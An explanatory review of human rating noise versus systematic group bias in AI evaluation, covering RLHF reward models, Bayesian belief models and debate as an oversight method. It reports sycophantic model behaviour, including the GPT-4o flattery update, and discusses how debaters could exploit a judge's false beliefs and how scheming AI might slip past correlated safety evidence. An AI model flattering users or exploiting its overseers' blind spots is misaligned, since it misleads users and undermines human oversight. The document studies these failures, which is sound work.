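# Does Giving Human Evaluators More Evidence Remove Systematic Disagreement or Only Noise?

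## Noise, group differences and shared error in human ratings

In human evaluation of AI, people called raters judge what an AI system produces, for example by deciding which of two answers is better, whether a summary is faithful to its source, or whether a reply could do harm. Developers use these judgements to train and test AI systems, but raters disagree. Some of the disagreement is random, as when a tired rater misreads a sentence and gives a score they would not have given on another day. Some is systematic, as when raters from one political party, profession or cultural background consistently score an item higher than raters from another.

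Averaging over many raters removes the random part of their disagreement but not the systematic part. Researchers have therefore tried giving each rater more evidence, through a search engine, a set of sources, an AI assistant, or the arguments of two opposing advocates. This evidence may reduce systematic disagreement or only make individual ratings less erratic, depending on the kind of question and the source of the raters' differences. Ordinary measures of agreement can hide which of these has happened.

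### How ratings train and test AI systems

The best-known training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) describes in three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then show raters two answers to the same prompt, record which one the raters prefer, and use these choices to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. Finally, they adjust the language model to earn higher scores. In this last step, the reward model replaces the raters and scores answers that no human has seen.

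Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for contests between two items. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then

P(rater picks A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so a rater's generosity towards every answer cancels out, but a preference for one kind of answer does not. The fitting procedure uses only the raters' choices, and Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often not correct, just better than the other one in the rater's opinion.

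Suppose that two answers are equally good but differ in political slant. Four-fifths of the raters lean towards A by one point, and the other fifth lean towards B by one point. The first group picks A 73% of the time and the second picks it 27% of the time, so the pooled votes favour A by 64% to 36%. The best-fitting scores then put A ahead by 0.57, when the lead should be zero. Collecting more votes makes the estimate of 0.57 more precise but does not move it towards zero. Careless clicking, by contrast, pulls every vote split towards 50–50 and shrinks the gaps between scores, but given enough votes the better answer still comes out ahead.

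Training then amplifies the raters' preference. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse an idealised final step in which the trained model gives each answer in proportion to its original probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the reward and β measures how hard the training pushes. Suppose the model used to give A and B equally often, and a 64–36 split among raters produces a reward lead of 0.57. The odds become 1.8 to 1 at β = 1, which matches the raters' split, and about 17 to 1 at β = 5, which means the model gives the preferred answer about 95% of the time.

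They study sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse a user's false belief. In their analysis, the amplification occurs even when the preference data are unlimited and free of noise. To find out how often real reward models have the bias that causes it, they took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief to each, and generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the endorsing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of these prompts. On those prompts, picking the top-scoring answer out of N made sycophancy more common as N grew, while it made sycophancy rarer on prompts where the correcting answers had the higher average.

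Reward models can also exaggerate patterns in the data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that superficial features of answers correlated at +0.36 with the choices of trained preference models and at −0.12 with people's choices.

If the raters who test a system share the bias of the raters who trained it, the test will not reveal the problem. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to a combination of changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before the release, OpenAI tested the update with a small number of users, who seemed to like it, though some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. The company gave more weight to the users' response and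 released the update, then began withdrawing it three days later.

Human votes were still used both to train models and to evaluate them in 2026. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model to about 5 million votes from Arena, a public site where users choose between the outputs of two models. When they trained an image generator on that reward alone, the reward kept rising while image quality levelled off and then fell. They attribute this to properties that pairwise votes barely capture, such as whether a picture contains every object in the request, so the decline did not come from one group outvoting another. They then added explicit checklists to the reward and used Arena votes to measure the improvement.

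Human votes are no longer the only source of such signals. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes preferences and rubrics (written lists of criteria) as the two dominant forms of supervision where answers can't be checked automatically. AI models now supply much of the feedback, and Lambert puts their cost at under a cent per judgement, compared with a dollar or more for a human one. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data are noisy with little bias, while AI feedback is biased with little noise. Given what Shapira and colleagues found, human data have little bias only in comparison with AI feedback.

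### The three-part model

A simple model separates the quantities at issue. It comes from Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021), in *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, who devised it to interpret an experiment on news articles:

rating = truth + group offset + rater noise.

Truth is an item's correct rating. The group offset is the difference between that rating and the average rating a whole group of raters would give the item. It depends on both the group and the item, so the same group may be too harsh on one article and too lenient on the next. Directional disagreement occurs when offsets differ between groups, so that a rater's group predicts which way their rating leans. Rater noise is an individual's departure from the group's average, without consistent direction. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) lists inattention,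 fatigue, poor task design and ambiguous instructions among its causes.

Now take a panel of n raters in which each group k has a fixed share w_k and an offset g_k, and let the noise of a single rating have variance σ². If the noise is independent from rater to rater, the expected squared error of the panel's mean is

(Σ w_k g_k)² + σ²/n.

Panel size affects only the second term. For example, if an item's true value is 5 on a 7-point scale and two groups of raters have offsets of +1 and −1, one group averages 6 and the other 4. If the noise in individual ratings has a standard deviation of 1.5, the noise in the mean of 25 ratings has a standard deviation of 1.5/√25 = 0.3. But if 20 of the 25 raters come from the first group, the panel's expected mean is 5 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 5.6, which is 0.6 too high. The expected squared error is 0.36 + 0.09 = 0.45. Hiring 2,500 raters in the same proportions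 lowers it to about 0.36, and adding more cannot bring it below 0.36.

Rebalancing does far better here. Giving the two groups equal weight cancels their offsets exactly. It also relies heavily on the smaller group's five raters, which raises the noise in the mean to about 0.38, but the squared error still drops to 0.14. The offsets cancel only because they happen to be equal and opposite around the truth, and nobody running a real panel can tell whether that is the case.

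Evidence affects the raters themselves, and it could do so in several ways. The table shows how four of these would change the ratings of the 80/20 panel of 25. The calculations do not account for the rating scale's maximum of 7.

| Effect of the evidence | Group averages | Gap between groups | Noise in the panel mean | Expected panel mean | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 and 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.30 | 5.6 | 0.45 |
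| Halves the noise | 6.0 and 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.15 | 5.6 | 0.38 |
| Halves the offsets | 5.5 and 4.5 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 5.3 | 0.18 |
| Raises every rating by 0.5 | 6.5 and 4.5 | 2.0 | 0.30 | 6.1 | 1.30 |
| Lowers every rating by 0.5 | 5.5 and 3.5 | 2.0 | 0.30 | 5.1 | 0.10 |

Halving the noise makes individual raters agree more but barely reduces the error of a panel this size, because averaging had already removed most of the noise. Halving the offsets cuts the error by more than half. In the last two cases, all ratings shift by half a point, up in one case and down in the other. The differences between raters stay the same, but one shift nearly triples the squared error and the other removes most of it. An experimenter who measured only agreement would report in both cases that the evidence had no effect.

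A shared error is one that all groups make in the same direction. Measuring agreement cannot detect it, and the error can even increase measured agreement. A common measure of agreement is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variation in single ratings that comes from differences between items. If a misleading source raises everyone's ratings of some articles but not others, the increase counts as a difference between the articles, so the ICC can rise while the ratings become less accurate.

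### Agreement without accuracy

Three experts and five crowdworkers rated the same 1,600 machine-written news summaries in a dataset called SummEval. Narayanan (2026) compared the two panels in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*. Both panels were internally consistent. For coherence, the reliability of the panel's average was 0.79 among the experts and 0.83 among the crowdworkers, on a scale where 1 means no noise. But the two panels' averages were almost uncorrelated, with correlations from 0.006 to 0.072 across the four qualities they rated. Checking agreement within each panel would not have revealed this. The crowd's ratings varied with the news article and hardly at all with the system that had written the summary. Narayanan does not claim to know which panel was right or why they diverged. The experts also saw one another's first-round scores before rating again,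 and their agreement on a standard index rose from 0.41 in the first round to 0.71 in the second.

Noise may also fail to average out if raters' errors are correlated. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) gives the variance of the mean of n ratings as σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n] when any two errors have correlation ρ. With ρ = 0.1, the noise in the mean in the example above is 0.55 instead of 0.3, and no number of raters can bring it below 0.47. The same formula applies to lasting preferences that judges pick up from common training. Averaging twelve judges whose preferences correlate at 0.9 reduces this bias only about as much as averaging 1.1 independent judges would. Their noise still falls to 0.29 of a single judge's, so the panel looks precise even though it is almost as biased as any one member.

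Working conditions might have a similar effect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that long exposure to distressing material could shift what raters reward. If it shifts most of them the same way, averaging their ratings does not remove the shift, even when the raters never influence each other. The paper includes a plan for testing this hypothesis but does not measure the effect.

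Arbuzov notes that Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, in their work on noise, reserve "bias" for the error common to all judges and count lasting differences between judges as noise. The three-part model also counts a personal quirk as rater noise, since it averages out over many raters (though not over many ratings by one rater), but it treats a lasting difference between groups as an offset.

### Questions of fact, questions of value

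The discussion so far has assumed that there is a correct rating. This is true for questions of fact, such as whether a drug interaction is dangerous, even if nobody on the panel knows the answer. But there may be no correct rating for a question of value. For example, looking up more information can't settle whether a joke about religion is in poor taste. In such cases, the group offset can only mean the difference between the groups' average ratings, and closing that gap with more evidence doesn't in itself make anyone more accurate.

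Many rating tasks mix questions of fact with questions of value, and rating harmfulness is the usual example. Someone rating a reply about extreme fasting has to judge both whether it will lead readers to hurt themselves, which is a question of fact, and how much risk justifies withholding information from adults, which is a question of value. Two groups may score the reply differently because they disagree about either question, and a single score does not show which.

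Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, uses the example of "harmful" to distinguish three roles that raters can play. They may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. They may provide evidence, either about a fact or about what a community believes. Or they may represent the public, with the authority to decide what counts as harmful. Coyne argues that agreement between raters is a sensible check on quality when they extend the designers' judgement or report on facts, because there is an answer for them to converge on, but not when their job is to represent a divided population.

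Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, place tasks on a scale from objective to subjective. At one end are tasks about content anyone can observe, such as counting how often a name occurs in a document. In the middle are tasks with clear guidelines but some real ambiguity. At the other end are tasks such as spotting sexist or political language, which draw on the rater's own beliefs and experience. Kraus and Kroll warn against forcing agreement on these subjective tasks, retelling a case in which researchers classified television programmes by violence. The rules were so exact that coders agreed closely, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Kraus and Kroll also argue that subjective tasks contain ordinary noise, because people misread questions about values too, so researchers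 who want to preserve value differences in the data still have reason to remove the noise.

The squared-error formula still applies to questions of value if the truth is replaced with another target, such as the public's average opinion. Differences between people are then not errors in themselves. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) states that heterogeneity "becomes error only through mis-weighting". If the public is split 50–50 between the two groups in the example, the target is 5 and the 80/20 panel misses it by 0.6 on average. If the public is split 80–20, the target is 5.6 and the same panel is right on average. Statistics can't determine whether the public's average should settle the matter.

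### Where offsets come from

A group's ratings can differ systematically from those of other groups for several reasons. Its members may know more or less about the subject, or weigh the same harms differently. They may have had experiences that others lack, as when people who have been the target of a coded insult recognise it and others miss it. Or they may want a particular answer because it makes their party look good or lets them avoid an unwelcome conclusion.

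The word "bias" fits some of these cases better than others. In statistics it covers any consistent error, so a group that is merely uninformed about a question of fact is biased. In ordinary speech it implies a fault in how someone judges, which is fair to say only of a rater who wants a particular answer and bends their judgement to get it. When experience brings a group closer to the truth, everyone else has the consistent error. Neither sense applies to a pure question of value. Resnick and colleagues split the offset into imperfect expertise and ideological bias, but concede that they cannot separate the two with their data. They add that offsets may also express values or lived experience, in which case a designer might prefer to display them rather than remove them.

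Evidence most easily resolves disagreements caused by missing knowledge, because a good source supplies that knowledge. When raters disagree because their values differ, evidence can help only if some of them hold their position because of a mistaken belief about the facts.

Evidence here means information about an item that a rater gets beyond the item itself. It may be a source, such as a news report that the rater finds or receives, or context, such as who wrote a message, what came before it and where it appeared. It may also be an argument for or against a rating, from another person or an AI system, or just an AI system's verdict that a claim is false. Extra raters, clearer instructions and payment for accuracy are not evidence, because they give the rater no new information about the item.

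If an AI system gives every rater the same wrong verdict, the raters who trust it all shift their ratings in the same direction, as in the case where every rating rose by half a point. Raters who search on their own may also find bad sources, but probably different ones, so their errors are less likely to align.

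## What models of belief and error predict when evidence is added

Under Bayes' rule, the standard account of how people ought to revise their beliefs given evidence, two raters with different prior beliefs will move toward agreement after reading enough of the same sources if they agree on how strongly those sources support a claim. If they disagree about that, more sources can push them further apart. Researchers who design methods for overseeing AI often leave beliefs out of their models. They assume the human judge gives some wrong answers and ask how many a method can tolerate.

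### Two raters and one source

Bayes' rule is simplest when written in odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

Suppose an AI system's answer contains a factual claim. One rater, the believer, gives the claim a 0.8 chance of being true, which is odds of 4:1. Another, the doubter, gives it 0.2, or 1:4. Both then read a news report that they consider four times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. The believer's odds rise to 16:1, a probability of 0.94, and the doubter's rise to 1:1, a probability of 0.50. The gap between their probabilities shrinks from 0.60 to 0.44.

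The gap in log odds has not changed. Multiplying both raters' odds by 4 adds ln 4 to each logarithm, so they are still ln 16, or 2.77, apart. The probabilities converge only because the believer's probability has little room left to rise. After three such reports the believer is at 0.996 and the doubter at 0.94, a gap of about 0.05.

Even when raters interpret the evidence the same way, the gap between them can widen before it closes. Raters who start at 0.20 and 0.01 move to 0.50 and 0.04 after one report, widening the gap from 0.19 to 0.46. An experiment that supplied only one report would record this as polarisation.

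If the doubter distrusts the newspaper and thinks it twice as likely to print such a report if the claim is false as if it is true, the doubter's belief falls to 0.11 while the believer's rises to 0.94. The table compares this case with milder degrees of distrust. The believer treats every report as 4:1 evidence for the claim.

| Doubter's reading of each report | Doubter after one report | Gap after one | Doubter after three reports | Gap after three |
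|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4:1 (full trust) | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| 2:1 (partial trust) | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 1:1 (no information) | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 1:2 (points the other way) | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

If raters differ only in their priors, their log-odds stay a fixed distance apart, but enough evidence still brings their probabilities close together. If they also read the reports differently, each report adds to the distance. Partial trust in the source only delays agreement. A doubter who gives each report a likelihood ratio of 2:1 needs six reports to reach the odds that three would produce at 4:1. A doubter with no trust in the source never moves, and one who actively distrusts it moves further from agreement with each report. One source that both sides trust may therefore reduce disagreement on a divided panel more than ten that only one side trusts.

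These calculations treat the reports as independent given whether the claim is true. Three newspapers that reprint one agency story amount to a single report, so a rater who counts them as three will be overconfident.

Bayes' rule also applies only to beliefs, and ratings can depend on values too. Suppose two raters score the harmfulness of a reply by multiplying the probability of an injury by a weight for how much an injury matters to them, and their weights are 10 and 5. If both put the probability at 0.1, their scores are 1 and 0.5. Evidence that convinces both of them that the probability is 0.6 moves the scores to 6 and 3. The raters agree on the probability before and after seeing the evidence, but the gap between their scores grows sixfold, from 0.5 to 3.

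### What the theorem on merging opinions guarantees

In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the best-known result about agreement in the long run. It concerns two people who watch the same endless stream of data and start with different probabilities, P and Q, for what could appear in it. The theorem assumes that Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, meaning that Q gives zero probability to any event that has zero probability under P. The largest difference between the two people's probabilities for any future event then shrinks to zero as the data accumulate, with probability 1 according to Q. If the condition holds in both directions, both people expect this to happen. QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* explains the two-way condition as agreement about which events are possible, however much the two people disagree about how probable those events are.

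Merging can be slow. QuantEcon simulates a sceptic who expects a coin to land heads 11% of the time and an optimist who expects 89%, and shows both of them tosses of a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. (Strictly, a related theorem covers this case, where the coin's bias is fixed.) After 600 tosses, which is more than the number of sources any rater reads about one claim, their forecasts for the next toss differ by about one percentage point. But the distance between their full beliefs about the coin is still 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, down from 0.99 at the start.

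Absolute continuity is also a stronger assumption than it looks. A rater who gives a claim zero probability will never move, since zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is zero. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, argue that rationality doesn't require absolute continuity and that assuming it builds in a great deal of agreement. Whether two people satisfy it doesn't depend on how close their opinions are, since they can satisfy it with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 but not with 0 and 0.000001. Nielsen and Stewart prove that under a weaker assumption a Bayesian must still be certain that either consensus or polarisation will occur, but can no longer be certain that it will be consensus.

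Blackwell and Dubins' theorem is also hard to apply in practice because it is about forecasts of data, whereas a rater has to answer a question. Two raters may agree on what the next fifty articles about a vaccine will report and still disagree about whether the vaccine is safe, because they disagree about what such articles show. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) build on this distinction in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*. In the textbook model, everyone knows how often each kind of signal appears when a claim is true and when it is false. Acemoglu and colleagues instead assume "full support", meaning that each person gives at least some probability to every possible frequency, including frequencies that would make the signals misleading.

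They prove that however close this model comes to the textbook one, some form of the remaining uncertainty leaves lasting and substantial disagreement. Here is a rough version of one of their examples, with illustrative frequencies filled in. Two people give a claim prior probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. The first expects 70% of reports to be favourable if the claim is true and 30% if it is false. The second expects 72% and 28%. Each allows for very small deviations from these figures and gives a tiny probability to the reports carrying no information. If the favourable share settles at 70%, the first person becomes almost certain that the claim is true. The second person, who expected about 72% or 28%, concludes that the reports are uninformative and keeps a belief of 2/3. Whatever the share turns out to be, the two end up at least about a third apart, even though each was nearly certain beforehand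 that they would learn the truth and that the other would not.

People come to doubt their sources in this way. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of inspectors looking for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at three sites would look like proof, but residue at every site in the country would suggest the instruments were faulty.

How much this matters for a rating task is less clear. The result depends on how quickly the probability a person assigns to a frequency falls as the frequency becomes more surprising. In the paper's main family of examples, agreement is fragile with thick-tailed distributions such as the Pareto but robust with the normal distribution. Acemoglu and colleagues also prove that when the uncertainty is small, beliefs move close together and stay there for a long time before they separate. A rater who reads five search results is far from the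 limit of infinite evidence, and the coarse differences in trust shown in the table above are likely to matter far more.

### When the same evidence drives people apart

Nielsen and Stewart show formally that two Bayesians who see the same evidence can move in opposite directions only if their likelihood ratios fall on opposite sides of 1. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) gives an example of how reasonable people can read the same evidence in opposite ways. Two onlookers glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones, and both see that white is winning. One believes that Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the stronger player, while the other believes that Smith is playing black and concludes that Jones is stronger.

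Jern and colleagues then ask when this can happen between people who agree on how the evidence comes about and differ only in their prior beliefs. If the evidence depends only on the claim, it can't, because both people must use the same likelihood ratio. It can happen when a third factor, like the colour of Smith's pieces, affects the evidence directly and not through the claim.

Jern and colleagues apply this to a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it doesn't, and each side became more convinced of its own view. In one of the reconstructions, the third factor is expert opinion. The supporter gives deterrence a probability of 0.8 but gives only a 0.2 chance that most experts agree. The opponent's numbers are the reverse. Both assume that when the expert consensus is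 right, a study supports it 90% of the time, and that when the consensus is wrong, researchers' bias makes a study equally likely to support or contradict it.

Two conflicting studies are then a sign that the consensus is wrong, because the probability of getting a result against deterrence and then one for it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if the consensus is wrong and only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 if it is right. The supporter already suspected that the experts were wrong to deny deterrence, so the supporter's belief in deterrence rises from 0.80 to 0.88. The opponent suspected that the experts were wrong to affirm it, so the opponent's belief falls from 0.20 to 0.12.

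Jern and colleagues claim only that their experiment can't rule out that participants reasoned like this, not that they did. Divergence also doesn't depend on carefully chosen probabilities. When they drew the probabilities at random, the kinds of structure that allow people to diverge produced divergence, though in only about 5 to 12% of trials.

Dorst, in *Rational Polarization*, objects that standard Bayesian models, including this one, cannot make predictable polarisation rational. They require a person's current belief to equal the average of the beliefs that person expects to hold later. The death penalty example obeys this rule. Before reading anything, the supporter should expect two favourable studies with a probability of 0.30, two unfavourable ones with 0.30, and a split with 0.40. These outcomes would lead to beliefs of 0.96, 0.54 and 0.88, which average exactly 0.80. So if partisans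 can foresee that a packet of evidence will harden their views, the model has no defence for them. (Survey experiments, which come later, test how partisans do update.)

The supporter's move to 0.88 also depends on treating the split as evidence. A supporter who knew that the experimenters always handed out one study on each side would learn nothing from the split, and in this model would stay at 0.80. A debate judge always hears a case for each answer, so the existence of two cases should not change any judge's belief.

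### Errors that raters share

Raters who rely on the same source, or who come from the same group, tend to make errors in the same direction. The formula given earlier for the variance of such a panel's mean is a standard result in statistics and takes one line to derive. The variance of a mean of n ratings is the sum of all their variances and covariances, divided by n². If each rating has error variance σ² and any two errors have correlation r, there are n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of rσ², so

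variance of the mean = (1/n²)[nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] = σ²[r + (1 − r)/n].

The first term in the brackets doesn't depend on n, so the floor is rσ², the same as for 1/r independent raters. With r = 0.3, 25 raters are equivalent to about 3.0 independent ones, and 2,500 raters are equivalent to about 3.3.

The same terms can describe a group offset. The two groups described earlier have offsets of +1 and −1 and individual noise with a standard deviation of 1.5. Suppose a company recruits its whole panel from one of them but can't tell which. For the company, a single rating's error has variance 1 + 2.25 = 3.25, and any two raters share the part that comes from their common offset, so r = 1/3.25 = 0.31. The floor is 0.31 × 3.25 = 1, the square of the offset. If better evidence halves the raters' individual noise, σ² falls to 1.56 and r rises to 0.64, but the floor is still 1.

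The way evidence reaches raters can also make their previously independent errors correlated. Suppose 25 raters have no group offset, their individual noise has a variance of 2.25, and each source has an error with a variance of 1 that carries over fully into the rating. If each rater finds a different source, the variance of the panel's mean is 3.25/25 = 0.13. If they all read the same source, it is 1 + 2.25/25 = 1.09, more than eight times as large. Yet the single-source panel appears to agree more, because its ratings vary around their own mean with a variance of about 2.25 instead of 3.25. Real searches fall between these two cases, because raters who type similar queries see similar results.

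### The human as an unreliable oracle

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, a human judge decides between them, and training rewards the winner. In a May 2025 post for the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Geoffrey Irving modelled the judge's errors by treating the human as a stochastic oracle. In computer science, an oracle is something a procedure can question but not look inside. This one is stochastic because each answer is drawn at random from a probability distribution that depends on the question x.

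An idealised procedure, M, reaches a verdict by putting a great many small questions to a human. Running M in full would require too many answers, so debate serves as a shortcut that examines only the disputed steps. M's verdict is safe only if it withstands both random and systematic human error, which need different remedies. Resampling, or asking the same question again, reduces random error. If the human answers correctly 70% of the time, the majority of 101 independent answers is correct more than 99.9% of the time. If the human answers correctly only 30% of the time, the majority is wrong equally often. The only way around a systematic error is to ask different questions. A judge who is consistently wrong about whether a program is secure might still be right about whether line 40 checks the length of a password.

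M can do this only with a list of the questions to avoid, and nobody has one. Irving therefore makes the weaker assumption that the human is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ, without assuming that anyone knows which ones. In the debate, Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute it. An extra rule lets Bob mark questions for rejection, up to a fraction ε of μ. Whenever the debate depends on a marked question, he can replace the human's answer with any other.

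The rule protects the result because Bob can mark the questions the human gets wrong, so Alice can't win by exploiting those errors. But Bob can also erase correct answers. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can overwrite ten answers. If Alice's true statement has eleven separate supports, each resting on one answer and sufficient on its own, Bob can't remove them all and she wins. If it has only ten, he can remove every one. Irving says that when the debaters have unlimited ability, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that withstands an ε-fraction of errors. He is less sure what happens when their abilities are limited.

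What the assumption requires then depends on μ, the distribution of questions on which ε is measured. μ could be a natural distribution, such as the questions people normally face, or the induced distribution of questions that trained debaters bring to the judge. Irving warns that the two are very different. If people are wrong on 1% of a million everyday questions, and the debaters steer every dispute towards those 10,000, the judge is wrong every time, even though the assumption holds for the million. Measuring ε on the induced distribution avoids this problem, and developers can learn that distribution by observing the trained debaters. But they must then assume that judges are nearly always right about questions that skilled opponents have selected, and studies of ordinary human judgement can't support that assumption.

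Bob's list of marked questions would also be far too long to write down. Irving suggests saving a snapshot of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate and asking it about each question as it comes up. Resetting Cliff after every question keeps its answers consistent, and testing it on questions drawn from μ shows whether it rejects too many. But Cliff would need to have worked out a great deal in advance, and Irving does not yet have a solution to that.

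In the comments, Wei Dai, a computer scientist, asked how anyone could establish ε by experiment when many of the questions have no known answer to check the human against. Dai also offered a pessimistic analogy in which the human is replaced by an oracle that knows whether any given computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one program, T. The answers that bear on T are a tiny fraction of the answers about all programs, so Bob can overwrite all of them. Alice then has little chance of winning unless she can prove her claim about T without the oracle.

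Irving suggested two ways to choose ε. Larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes produce better answers, and comparing these with ordinary answers gives some idea of ε if μ is known. Alternatively, developers could raise ε until the method stops making progress on useful tasks, then lower it a little. Irving admits that the second option "isn't amazing", and it measures how much protection against error the method can tolerate, not how often people are wrong. The expert comparison is better, but it won't reveal any error that the experts share with everyone else.

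Dai's analogy also fits politics well, because a group's systematic errors are unlikely to be spread evenly over all questions. If 1% of everyday questions concern immigration, a judge could get all of them wrong and still satisfy ε = 1%. On a pure question of value, no answer counts as an error in the model, and the oracle's answer depends on whose opinion it represents.

### Falsehoods the judge already believes

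*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed the method, raises the more basic worry that a judge may already believe a debater's lie. Debate rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. That claim may fail if Alice opens with a falsehood the judge already believes, because a debate follows a single line of argument and Bob's refutation may rely on premises that both debaters accept but the judge rejects. The paper connects this with belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion rather than by whether its logic holds. In Bayesian terms, such a judge gives Bob's argument a likelihood ratio close to 1 however good it is, so further arguments of the same kind do little to change the judge's mind.

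Irving and colleagues suggest that developers could take a majority vote among judges, give more weight to better judges, improve the instructions, train people to judge, or identify the questions that people can't judge reliably. A majority vote helps only with errors that most judges don't make. Weighting could backfire if better judges are identified by comparing them with the majority, which is one of the paper's suggestions, because on a question that most people get wrong this would favour the judges who share the mistake. Training and better instructions are more promising because they act on the bias itself. The paper also proposes testing whether longer debates reduce bias on a subject where people's unaided answers are biased. Experiments with opposed judges have since examined a version of this question.

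More recent designs partly avoid the problem by restricting the subject matter. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline an argument that a debate-trained AI researcher would be safe to use inside an AI company. They assume that human input rewards correct answers reliably enough. They also exclude value judgements and limit the system to technical questions, on which they expect people to have less systematic bias. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda on human error in training data, likewise assumes that each output has a true quality that someone could in principle discover. It lists as open problems whether pooling raters, letting them talk to each other or weighting them by confidence would reduce systematic error. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, name biased judgement and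 contested values as separate bottlenecks, so solving the first would leave the second in place.

Evaluators can judge every individual item correctly and still reach a wrong overall conclusion. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes ten AI-produced research papers that each give evidence that a new AI system is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). Together the papers are reassuring if they are independent, but the true risk is much higher if they all rest on the same theory of how AI systems behave.

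For illustration, suppose a system is initially equally likely to be scheming or safe. Each paper is certain to be favourable if the system is safe and has a 50% chance of being favourable if it is scheming. Ten independent favourable papers then cut the probability of scheming to 0.1%. But suppose there is also a 10% chance that the theory the papers share is wrong, in which case all ten would be favourable whether or not the system is scheming. Even if evaluators read every paper correctly, the probability of scheming is then about 9%, roughly ninety times higher.

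Bowkis and colleagues trace such correlations to three sources. AI researchers that share training data and weights make similar mistakes, human reviewers share biases, and whole fields share methods and assumptions. Training on human approval adds to the difficulty because it tends to leave the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice. Some dependencies appear only in groups larger than a pair of papers, so the variance formula, which uses a single correlation r, would not capture them.

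Debate in its present form doesn't solve this. It breaks a claim down into a deductive argument, in which one false step defeats the conclusion, so the judge needs to check only the step in dispute. Ten pieces of partial evidence don't combine that way. Having an AI system select a few key papers would simplify the task, but the reviewers would then have to trust that system. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an AI system condense a large body of research into a few new and more informative studies. People could check these closely and would have fewer correlated results to combine.

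## What rating datasets show about who disagrees

Measuring a group offset requires knowing each rater's group, which most rating datasets don't record. Where researchers have collected this information, a rater's background usually explains less than a tenth of the variation in single ratings. That is still enough to matter when a developer averages many ratings, and for some kinds of content the direction of the difference between groups is easy to predict.

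### Datasets that record raters' backgrounds

*DICES Dataset* (2023) describes two sets of adversarial chatbot conversations that raters judged for safety. In the larger set, 173 raters in the United States and India each judged some of the 990 conversations, and each conversation received 60 to 70 ratings. In the smaller set, 123 American raters each judged all 350 conversations on 16 safety criteria, though the published results use only 104 of these raters. Because everyone in the smaller set judged the same conversations, a rater can't appear lenient just from having received milder ones.

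*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) contains 1,500 people's ratings of chatbot answers, many on divisive subjects. The raters include samples that match the British and American censuses. The dataset links each rating to a detailed profile of the rater, and raters were deliberately given no definition of a good answer. *PluriHarms* (2026) contains ratings of how harmful prompts are, all from raters based in the United States. Both the prompt and the rater's traits affected these ratings, and predictions tailored to individual raters were more accurate than predictions of the consensus.

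*Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) reports two online studies in which people of differing politics rated the toxicity of posts that contained anti-Black language, African American English or vulgarity. More conservative raters, and those who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. Because the direction of this systematic difference depended on the kind of post, no single correction for conservative raters would remove it.

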